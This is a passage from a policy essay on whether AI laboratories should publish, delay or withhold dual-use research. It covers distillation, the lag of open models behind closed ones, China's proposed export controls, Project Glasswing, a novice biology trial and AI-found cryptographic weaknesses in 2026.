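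No government has adopted the grading scheme. It would work best for new data, since laboratories around the world already have copies of existing data. Large institutions could probably afford the secure computers and handle the paperwork, but a small laboratory in a country with frequent outbreaks might lose access to data from its own patients. The people who assign the levels would need to hear from such laboratories, and to lower a dataset's level if it proved less dangerous than they had feared.

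## Whether withholding research delays dangerous users

Withholding research hurts outside scientists and smaller companies, so it is justified only if it delays the people it is meant to stop. LeCun expects hostile rivals to catch up after a delay, and supporters of vetting reply that a delay may be all defenders need. Which side is right depends on how long the delay lasts and for whom. According to a Business Standard column about the American restrictions of 2026, a government that withholds a powerful model must make the "fairly stringent assumptions" that the laboratories will comply, that the technology will not leak, and that nobody will replicate it.

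### How withheld knowledge gets out

Other people may independently discover a withheld result, as physicists in Paris and at Columbia did in 1939 when both groups found that fission releases neutrons. AI laboratories work on similar problems with similar tools, and they can infer from a competitor's sudden price cut that a saving is possible.

People also take knowledge to new employers. Ding and Anderson mention in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, for example, that Tencent's chief AI scientist used to work for OpenAI. An engineer who changes jobs can respect every confidentiality agreement and still know which approaches fail.

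Theft can be faster than either, as it was for the Soviet bomb programme. A training method is less immediately useful to a thief than a model's weights, but it is easier to smuggle out. An employee could memorise the main points of a method, while the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up more than a terabyte even at half a byte each.

A rival can also learn from a model without seeing its weights or any paper about it. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In an open letter quoted in CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*, technology companies define distillation as "using one model's outputs to help train or improve another" and say every major laboratory does it. OpenAI signed the letter, although it has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms, according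 to Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. Anthropic, which did not sign, has made similar accusations against Chinese firms.

Distillation gives the copier some of a model's abilities but not the method that produced them, and it may work poorly for the most dangerous skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is much weaker at hacking than the best American models. This would make sense if the American models refuse most hacking requests, since a copier would then collect few useful answers. Keeping papers secret does not prevent distillation. To do that, a laboratory has to control who uses the model and watch for suspicious patterns of questions.

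### An illustration with four rivals and a thief

Several slow routes can add up to a fast one. The following numbers are invented to show how.

Suppose a laboratory withholds its cheap training method, and each of four rivals would independently find it after 18 months on average. If a rival's chance of success is the same every month, it finds the method at a rate of 1/18 per month. Rates for independent routes add up, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds this rule into a larger model. The four rivals therefore have a combined rate of 4/18 per month, and the first succeeds after 18/4 = 4.5 months on average. The chance that at least one rival finds the method in the first month is 20 per cent, and the chance that none has found it after ten months is 11 per cent.

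A spy who would steal the method after nine months on average adds 2/18 per month to the rate. The total rises to 6/18, and the average wait until somebody else has the method falls to three months.

The first rival to succeed may not be dangerous. Suppose three of the four are careful companies that would also keep the method secret, and only the fourth is hostile. The hostile rival then has to find the method itself, which takes 18 months on average, or six if it also employs the spy. But if every rival would publish what it found, the hostile one would wait only 4.5 months on average, even without a spy. Joliot likewise worried that other researchers would publish despite Szilard's pact.

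The calculation assumes that the rivals' chances are constant and independent, but neither assumption is quite true. If all four are waiting for the same new chip, they may succeed at about the same time. Progress elsewhere in the field also makes a discovery easier each month, so the chance of success probably rises over time.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have measured how long it takes for a public substitute to appear. Once a developer publishes weights as capable as a closed model, people who could never have stolen or rediscovered the withheld research can use those weights.

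Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and around 7 points.

The lag in hacking skills seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its own cyber index at six to seven months. The two organisations used different tests, and Epoch looked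 at a newer model, GLM-5.3, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap is widening again. Commey notes that the institute's 2025 range came from internal tests with no public breakdown by model, so it is hard to check how much the gap narrowed.

Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If this estimate is right and also applies to Epoch's general index, the true lag is closer to eight months than four.

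The lag also depends on the skill. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it scored only three points below the best closed American model on a widely used general index, according to Rogin and Frankel in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. A government that withholds a model because of its hacking skills may therefore gain more time than the general index suggests.

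Even then, not everyone can use a published model immediately. Commey points out that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A small criminal group would have to rent them or wait for a smaller version. Other open models are very cheap to run. The British institute estimated that a long simulated attack on a computer network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models at advertised prices, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates exclude the attacker's labour and the work of getting access to a target.

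### Whether ideas spread as fast as models

The lag figures are about finished models, and a method can spread faster or more slowly than the models built with it. A developer that learns a method today may need months to get the chips, train a model and test it, which would make the lag in models longer than the lag in ideas. Better access to American papers would not fix a shortage of computing, which leading Chinese AI founders say has put their country roughly two years behind the United States (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

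The lag in models can also understate the lag in ideas. A company that distils a closed model may match its scores without learning how the developer trained it. The measurements also start when the closed model comes out, but the developer may have been using the method internally for a year by then.

Direct evidence on withheld ideas comes from individual cases. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and described its training method in a paper. Withholding the details therefore delayed a capable rival very little. But outsiders can't tell whether the two methods are the same, and OpenAI had already revealed in its announcement that this kind of training worked. DeepSeek may also have learned something from the outputs of OpenAI's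 models, as OpenAI alleges.

Ideas in cryptography stayed secret longer. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a way to encrypt messages without first sharing a secret key. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977. By 1974 IBM's cipher designers knew about a powerful code-breaking technique, now called differential cryptanalysis, and they kept it secret after talking to the US National Security Agency. Academics published it around 1990.

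We know about these cases only because somebody rediscovered the idea or the original inventors eventually spoke, so secrets that lasted longer are missing from the record. Far fewer people worked on ciphers in the 1970s than work on AI now, and there was much less money to be made. Many well-funded companies are looking for general methods that cut training costs, so such a method would probably stay secret for months rather than decades. An obscure technique with no commercial use could stay secret much longer.

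### Commey's model of who is delayed

Commey models how withholding affects different groups. In the model, a laboratory that already has a dual-use AI system can keep it on its own servers, give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any restrictions.

Whether a laboratory withholds its model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if it does. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software, and they may also have trouble finding a substitute.

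Commey ranks the four policies by their total value to society, W:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

The integral adds up the benefits b minus the expected harm H from now on. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts later years at rate ρ. I is a one-time loss, mainly from being unable to recall published weights. Harm grows disproportionately as the gap widens between what adversaries and defenders can do. Opportunistic misuse adds to the harm.

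#### What release adds for each group

Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so a group's average wait is 1/λ years. If the laboratory releases its model now instead of withholding it, the group's expected capability after t years rises by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. In Commey's baseline, the rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, the chance that a group still has no substitute is 39 per cent for the adversaries and 50 per cent for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it costs the defenders more capability than it costs the adversaries.

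The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, releasing the model adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability after a year as to defenders'. Opportunistic attackers hardly look for substitutes, so their λ is close to zero and withholding the model denies them nearly its full benefit. Withholding therefore works best against unskilled attackers and worst against a state that can steal the model or build its own.

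#### Which policy wins

With the baseline numbers, giving defenders early access for 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Publishing with safeguards scores −1.112, permanent control −1.459, and nearly unrestricted publication −1.955. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed at most two years.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs:

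| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Weights published at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then publication | 31.3% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% |
| Weights published with hardly any restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the inputs instead of estimating them from data, so these shares are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Its share also depends heavily on the amount of opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2 per cent in the highest. The adversaries' speed has a smaller effect, lowering the share from 25.3 per cent when they are slowest to 12.9 per cent when they are fastest.

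A laboratory can't use the model to decide what to do until somebody measures these quantities. Commey lists six that remain unmeasured, including how long sophisticated adversaries and defenders each take to get a substitute. The model also treats access as all or nothing and leaves out events that would help every group at once, such as a major leak.

The case for withholding general research methods is weaker than the case for withholding model weights. Withholding delays opportunistic attackers most, but they cannot use even a cheap training method unless they can pay to train a model. The organisations that can pay are mostly companies and states, which can also hire, spy and do their own research. Withholding a method still protects against unskilled attackers indirectly, because one of those organisations might otherwise use it to train a dangerous model and publish the weights.

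### When a short delay is worth having

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders can finish their work in that time. Suppose the cheap training method would let attackers build better hacking models, and defenders use the delay to find and repair software flaws. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they finish first, which is the defenders' rate divided by the sum of the defenders' and adversaries' rates. Applied to the illustration, and assuming that the first rival to get the method either misuses or publishes it, the formula gives these results:

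| Average time defenders need | Chance they finish first, with four rivals | Chance with four rivals and the spy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 75% |
| 3 months | 60% | 50% |
| 12 months | 27% | 20% |

A browser company that can send a fix to all its users within weeks would gain a lot from the delay, while hospitals that replace equipment over several years would gain little. If the laboratory plans to publish after three months, defenders who need three months on average have only a 49 per cent chance of finishing first, even without the spy.

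The delay also keeps the method from honest users, and once defenders have made their repairs, further secrecy gives them no extra protection. Commey therefore recommends tying early access to milestones such as tested patches rather than to a fixed number of months. He also shows that if a head start is the only benefit of waiting and every delay does some harm, the best delay shrinks towards zero as adversaries get faster.

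### China's open models and export controls

How long unskilled attackers have to wait depends largely on Chinese companies, which have released the strongest open-weight models since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. An American laboratory can withhold its own model but not a Chinese substitute. Lawfare reports that in June 2026, the day after the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of such limits. Z.ai must have trained the model before the restriction, so the restriction can have affected only when the model was released and how it was advertised.

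Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reports that K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a coding leaderboard within a day. The next day President Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, but in the same speech he called for monitoring and early warning systems to keep AI secure.

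By then Beijing was already considering restrictions. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that the government might put export controls on Chinese models. According to CNAS, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and one option was to bar their public release. People had predicted a crackdown since January 2025, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), but the open releases had continued. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) had also warned that the government's continued support for open weights was not guaranteed.

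#### The October draft

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three tests: training with at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, but four have passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that the controls concern models trained on "important data", a broad category of information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked.

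The draft would also ban the export of some AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, so the government, like a laboratory, may have more than one motive for secrecy.

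Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS in October, describes the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights and considers the effects on countries that rely on them. A complete halt is unlikely under the published terms, because open-source exports would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times. In August, Cheung and Wang had described Beijing's emerging policy as tiered, with basic models free to all, frontier models subject to security review, and the most sensitive models confined to China.

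Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an earlier ChinaTalk argument that Chinese laboratories could not keep training expensive models and giving them away. If other Chinese developers do the same as these companies, the gap between open and closed models could grow, and American laboratories would then delay unskilled attackers for longer by withholding research.

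#### Weights that are already public

Export controls do little about weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The United States' AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted any model whose developer had made it public. *The open weight paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights then outweighed the risks. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that the exemption also let a foreign developer that had used American-controlled chips escape the controls by publishing its model. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS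 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

China's draft similarly exempts technology already made public through open weights or scientific papers. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to hurry to release large models before the rules become final. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 20 November, although exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies.

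The draft covers methods as well as weights, including techniques for making training more efficient. A Chinese laboratory that used a new method of this kind in a model above the thresholds would therefore have to register before licensing it to a foreign company. The requirements for describing the method in a paper are less clear. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing, and Akin says the government has not settled which activities count.

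## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A published result reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, but one group may be able to do more with it than the other. Commey's model estimates how long each group would wait for a substitute if the result were not published. It is less informative about what each group could do with the result.

### What decides the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for judging whether a publication will prevent more misuse than it causes. By its main criteria, publication helps attackers little if they already have the knowledge, would soon discover it themselves, or lack the skill, money or equipment to use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they can turn the knowledge into protection and get that protection to everyone at risk.

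Whether publishing a flaw helps attackers or defenders more can depend on how many owners then repair their computers. In an invented example, fifteen criminal groups can already exploit a flaw, and publishing it would enable ten more. Without publication, owners would repair 30 per cent of the affected computers. A crude measure of danger is the number of groups multiplied by the share of computers still exposed, which is 15 × 0.70 = 10.5 if nobody publishes. If publication raises repairs to 90 per cent, the danger falls to 25 × 0.10 = 2.5. If it raises them only to 35 per cent, the danger rises to 25 × 0.65 = 16.25.

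The same considerations give different answers for different kinds of research:

| | Flaw in a web browser | Way to make a virus spread more easily | Cheap way to train AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers would know anyway | Often a good deal, because they study the same code | Probably little, because few of them do such research | Well-funded rivals may find it within months |
| Whether attackers can use it | Many can once somebody writes the attack program | Only with a laboratory and practical skill | Only with a lot of computing |
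| Whether defenders can use it | Yes, by correcting the code | Partly, for surveillance and vaccine design | Yes, to train defensive models, but not to stop others using the method |
| How fast a fix spreads | Days or weeks with automatic updates | Months or years | There is no single fix |

Software security researchers usually tell the software's maker about a flaw in private and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline pushes a slow company to act, and customers learn from the publication that they need the update.

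Nobody can update a human immune system the way they can update software. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, and companies designed vaccines within days. Regulators authorised the first widely used ones about eleven months later, and many countries waited much longer for doses. Publishing the genome was still clearly right, because the virus was already spreading and an attacker gained almost nothing from the sequence. Publishing a method for making a harmless virus dangerous would be harder to justify, because an attacker might have no other way to learn it and the response would depend on the same slow vaccine system.

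Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their ideas about publication from software security without checking whether the conditions were the same. Disclosing a software flaw often favours the defence, but they think nobody can assume this for AI research. A better method for imitating voices, for example, helps attackers exploit people's trust in a familiar voice. Banks can add checks, but no software update can make everyone harder to fool.

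### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, turned the framework's concern with what attackers would know anyway into a formal test. They wanted people who warn about open models to show the marginal risk compared with closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

The analyst names a specific threat, describes how serious it is without the open model, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of how much the model adds to the threat, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. A model that writes perfect fraudulent emails may add little danger under this test, because criminals could already write good ones and the victim's spam filter and bank can still block the fraud. Kapoor and colleagues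 applied the test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of the steps. This was a criticism of the evidence in 2024, and it didn't show that later models would be safe.

The main objection is that small increases in risk accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a developer may release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 10 per cent over that baseline, ten successive releases can each pass and together multiply the chance by about 2.6. Two competing laboratories could even cite each other's releases to justify their own.

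Using a baseline from a fixed date would show how much risk has accumulated, but it wouldn't tell a laboratory whether to release its own model. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another set protects nobody, even if the total risk is high. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable test for a single release, provided that somebody also tracks the total risk and whether defences are keeping up. No single developer controls that total, and most have little reason to measure it.

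### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected defenders early access to it. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company said AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people.

Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws.

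These figures came from Anthropic, and outsiders could not check most of them because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The company published cryptographic fingerprints of some withheld reports, which will let it prove later that it already had them. The low repair rate was measured at the start of the project, before many maintainers had time to respond. It still shows why a count of discoveries is a poor measure of success, since a criminal who independently finds an unrepaired flaw can exploit it even if Anthropic already knows about it.

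Defenders can use up their head start if they find flaws faster than they can repair them. If a model finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers repair 200, 4,800 remain after six months. Open models lag roughly six months behind in hacking skills, so an attacker could then use one to look for the remaining flaws. More partners would help only if they could also write, test and install repairs.

The project left out most of the people who maintain software, including volunteers like the one in Portugal, and most hospitals, small companies and public bodies. They benefit when Microsoft or the Linux developers send out an update, but not if they depend on an obscure program that no partner examined or on equipment that nobody can update. A closed programme therefore protects widely used software well, but everything else much less well.

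In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of the web, tested the ordinary disclosure system. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that the security firm Calif found them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's developers issued emergency repairs on 21 October. Attempts to exploit the flaws then surged, and some organisations took their sites offline.

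Two teams found the flaws independently, so a third probably could have too, and keeping them secret permanently would have been risky. But the repair also effectively published the flaws, because an attacker could compare the old code with the new. The private warning gave PHP's developers time to write the repair, but it didn't protect websites whose owners installed the repair late.

### A laboratory trial with novices

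Evidence about biology is scarcer because researchers can't ethically watch people build a weapon. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues came as close as seems reasonable in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Both groups worked on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The internet-only group served as the baseline that Kapoor and colleagues ask for.

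The primary measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. Even that gap fell slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

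Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed an important effect. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, and even weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

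Computer-based tests gave a more worrying result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from February 2026, found that novices with AI answered biosecurity-related questions about four times as accurately as novices without it. The two results are compatible because a person can get the right instructions from a model and still contaminate the cells, and hands-on skill is the hardest part of the work to learn from text.

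Neither experiment tested what happens when a scientist publishes a dangerous method. A trained virologist already has the skills the novices lacked and may need only the missing idea. The novices' difficulty in the laboratory is therefore a reason to worry less about general biology knowledge in AI models, but not a good reason to publish a method that experts could follow.

### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

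In the second half of 2026, AI companies tried different publication policies for their discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. They published some discoveries in full, published others after a private review, and disclosed at least one only to governments and selected companies.

#### A weakness found before anyone relied on it

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that would resist future quantum computers. Anthropic also reported an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher.

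Anthropic released two technical papers and the files needed to reproduce the results, and said no production software had to change, according to The Hacker News (2026). Outsiders could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovered the secret key. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Attackers gained nearly nothing because HAWK had no users, and NIST learned of the weakness before it could approve the scheme.

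#### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic was more cautious in November with results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It shared drafts with the US government and, on 16 November, with several outside cryptographers. On 30 November it published four papers, and the cryptographers published their own verdict in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

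The main result is a quantum algorithm whose number of steps grows more slowly than that of earlier attacks as n, one measure of the lattice's size, increases. It can still be slower at the sizes people use. With invented formulas, an old attack might take 2^(n/2) steps and a new one 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the new attack is useless because it takes 2⁶⁴⁰ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the old one. At n = 4,096, the new attack takes fewer steps, 2¹⁴⁴⁰ compared with 2²⁰⁴⁸.

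The real standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more components. The review group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough for the new attack to break the smallest versions. It expects others to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the strongest settings they can, and be ready to replace any scheme that fails.

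The two-week delay let independent experts prevent a panic. Publication then let everyone else check both Anthropic and the reviewers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted others to test the work, find its limits and use it to guide stronger standards.

The review group also asked AI laboratories to report which of their attacks failed and how much effort they spent. Chris Peikert, a member of the group, had made a similar request on 20 November, according to The Block. A list of failed attacks could save an attacker some work, but defenders, who have to choose a replacement now, would learn from it which systems had survived a serious attempt.

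#### The discovery that remains secret

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for making and breaking codes, and two other offices wrote in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the companies or the algorithms. The next day the White House reported a meeting with AI companies about their September safety accord. It said officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment", made in the joint statement, that recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography (CNA, 2026).

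Many readers assumed this meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contradicted them on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he told journalists the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms already in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not say which algorithms it affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and he referred questions about who had found it to the NSA.

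At least one discovery behind the White House statement is therefore still secret. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". Gongora's *Digital security* reports that when somebody asked Prince what was affected, he answered that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Those two methods protect much of the internet.

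Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing the discovery. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA, in its accompanying guidance, temporarily accepts RSA with 3,072-bit keys for systems that can't yet be upgraded. That would be strange advice if somebody had found a practical way to break RSA at every key size. The NSA also doesn't say in the guidance that the methods it tells operators to remove have been weakened.

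Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives a fairly strong argument for some delay here. Whitehouse expects only states to be able to exploit the discovery, but the damage could be serious. Defenders mainly need to know which systems to replace and how urgently, and they can act without seeing the mathematics because the replacement standards already exist.

The secret would be hard to keep because several companies and two governments know it, and the repair will take years. President Trump's executive order of June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. Whitehouse says that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but the rest includes equipment that is slow to replace. The people keeping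 the secret have also announced that there is something to find, much as an early report that uranium could sustain a chain reaction would have done.

Delaying publication cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, either. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. A software patch protects a computer from the day its owner installs it, but new encryption doesn't protect files that have already been copied.

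Outsiders also can't check the claim that the threat is neither immediate nor widespread. The NSA may be right, but it also breaks foreign codes and could have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. The government is asking everyone to move to lattice-based standards, and people can judge that advice in a way they can't judge the secret discovery, because independent cryptographers have seen the published papers that raise the strongest known doubts about those standards.

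#### Choosing not to look

OpenAI has gone further than withholding results, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The Free Press Journal adds that he feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and that the company is continuing some work under strict need-to-know rules. OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

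A laboratory can't leak a weakness it hasn't found, which is an advantage when the repair would take years, but it also can't warn defenders. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT and a member of the review group, wrote in a post quoted by The Block that searching for weaknesses with AI "is a must", because it is better to find them before adversaries do. His argument is stronger when other laboratories are already searching, and Anthropic's papers covered one of the areas Chen had reportedly placed off limits.

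Researchers who avoid cryptography may still make discoveries about it. The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reports that OpenAI's release of more than 300 mathematical results in October worried leading cryptographers. The review group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. These attacks run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster in theory. Still, to prevent them, a censor would have had to stop a result in pure mathematics.

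### Where to publish, delay or restrict

The evidence favours publishing knowledge that helps people choose or correct a system before they depend on it. HAWK is the clearest case. The same applies to failed attacks, test methods, errors in safety claims, theoretical weaknesses with no practical attack, and information about a danger that is already spreading. A short private review is worthwhile if an early announcement could mislead people.

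Delaying publication makes sense when attackers can exploit a weakness and defenders can install a repair. For ordinary software, the delay should last until the repair is ready and the most exposed users have had a chance to install it, but the PHP case suggests weeks are safer than months. The secret cryptographic discovery also justifies withholding the method for a time. Naming the affected algorithms as soon as possible would help defenders much more than a general instruction to hurry, and officials could name them without publishing the attack. They would also need to set a date or condition for releasing the rest, since waiting until every old system is gone would amount to permanent secrecy.

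Restriction is easiest to defend for detailed methods of making pathogens more dangerous. Few attackers would find these methods alone, and no protection can reach everyone quickly. Skilled people could use them, so the novices' failures in Hong's trial do not weaken the case much. The case for restricting dangerous hacking models is less durable because open substitutes arrive within months. Restricting them makes sense mainly while defenders are using the time to fix vulnerabilities.

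General methods for training AI don't closely resemble any of these cases. They have no flaw that a defender could repair before publication, both sides can use them, and most of the attackers who could afford to use them could also discover or steal them. Evidence from browsers, viruses and ciphers therefore can't establish how much harm publishing such a method would do. It does suggest that a laboratory withholding one for security bears the burden of proof, and should be able to name the attack it fears and the defence it expects somebody to finish while the method is withheld.

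## Whether open research spreads power when computing is scarce

Suppose the laboratory with the cheap training method publishes it because it can't name an attack that secrecy would prevent. Readers now know the method, but they still need chips, data and customers. If the same few companies control all of these, more people will understand the technology without gaining any control over it.

### Open AI as a corporate strategy

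David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker made this objection in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 working paper that they later developed into an article in *Nature*. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes their argument that AI relies on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies", yet people still project the promises of open-source software onto it. A volunteer with a laptop can change an open-source program and run the new version, but full instructions for building a large language model would only let them study how it works, not train one.

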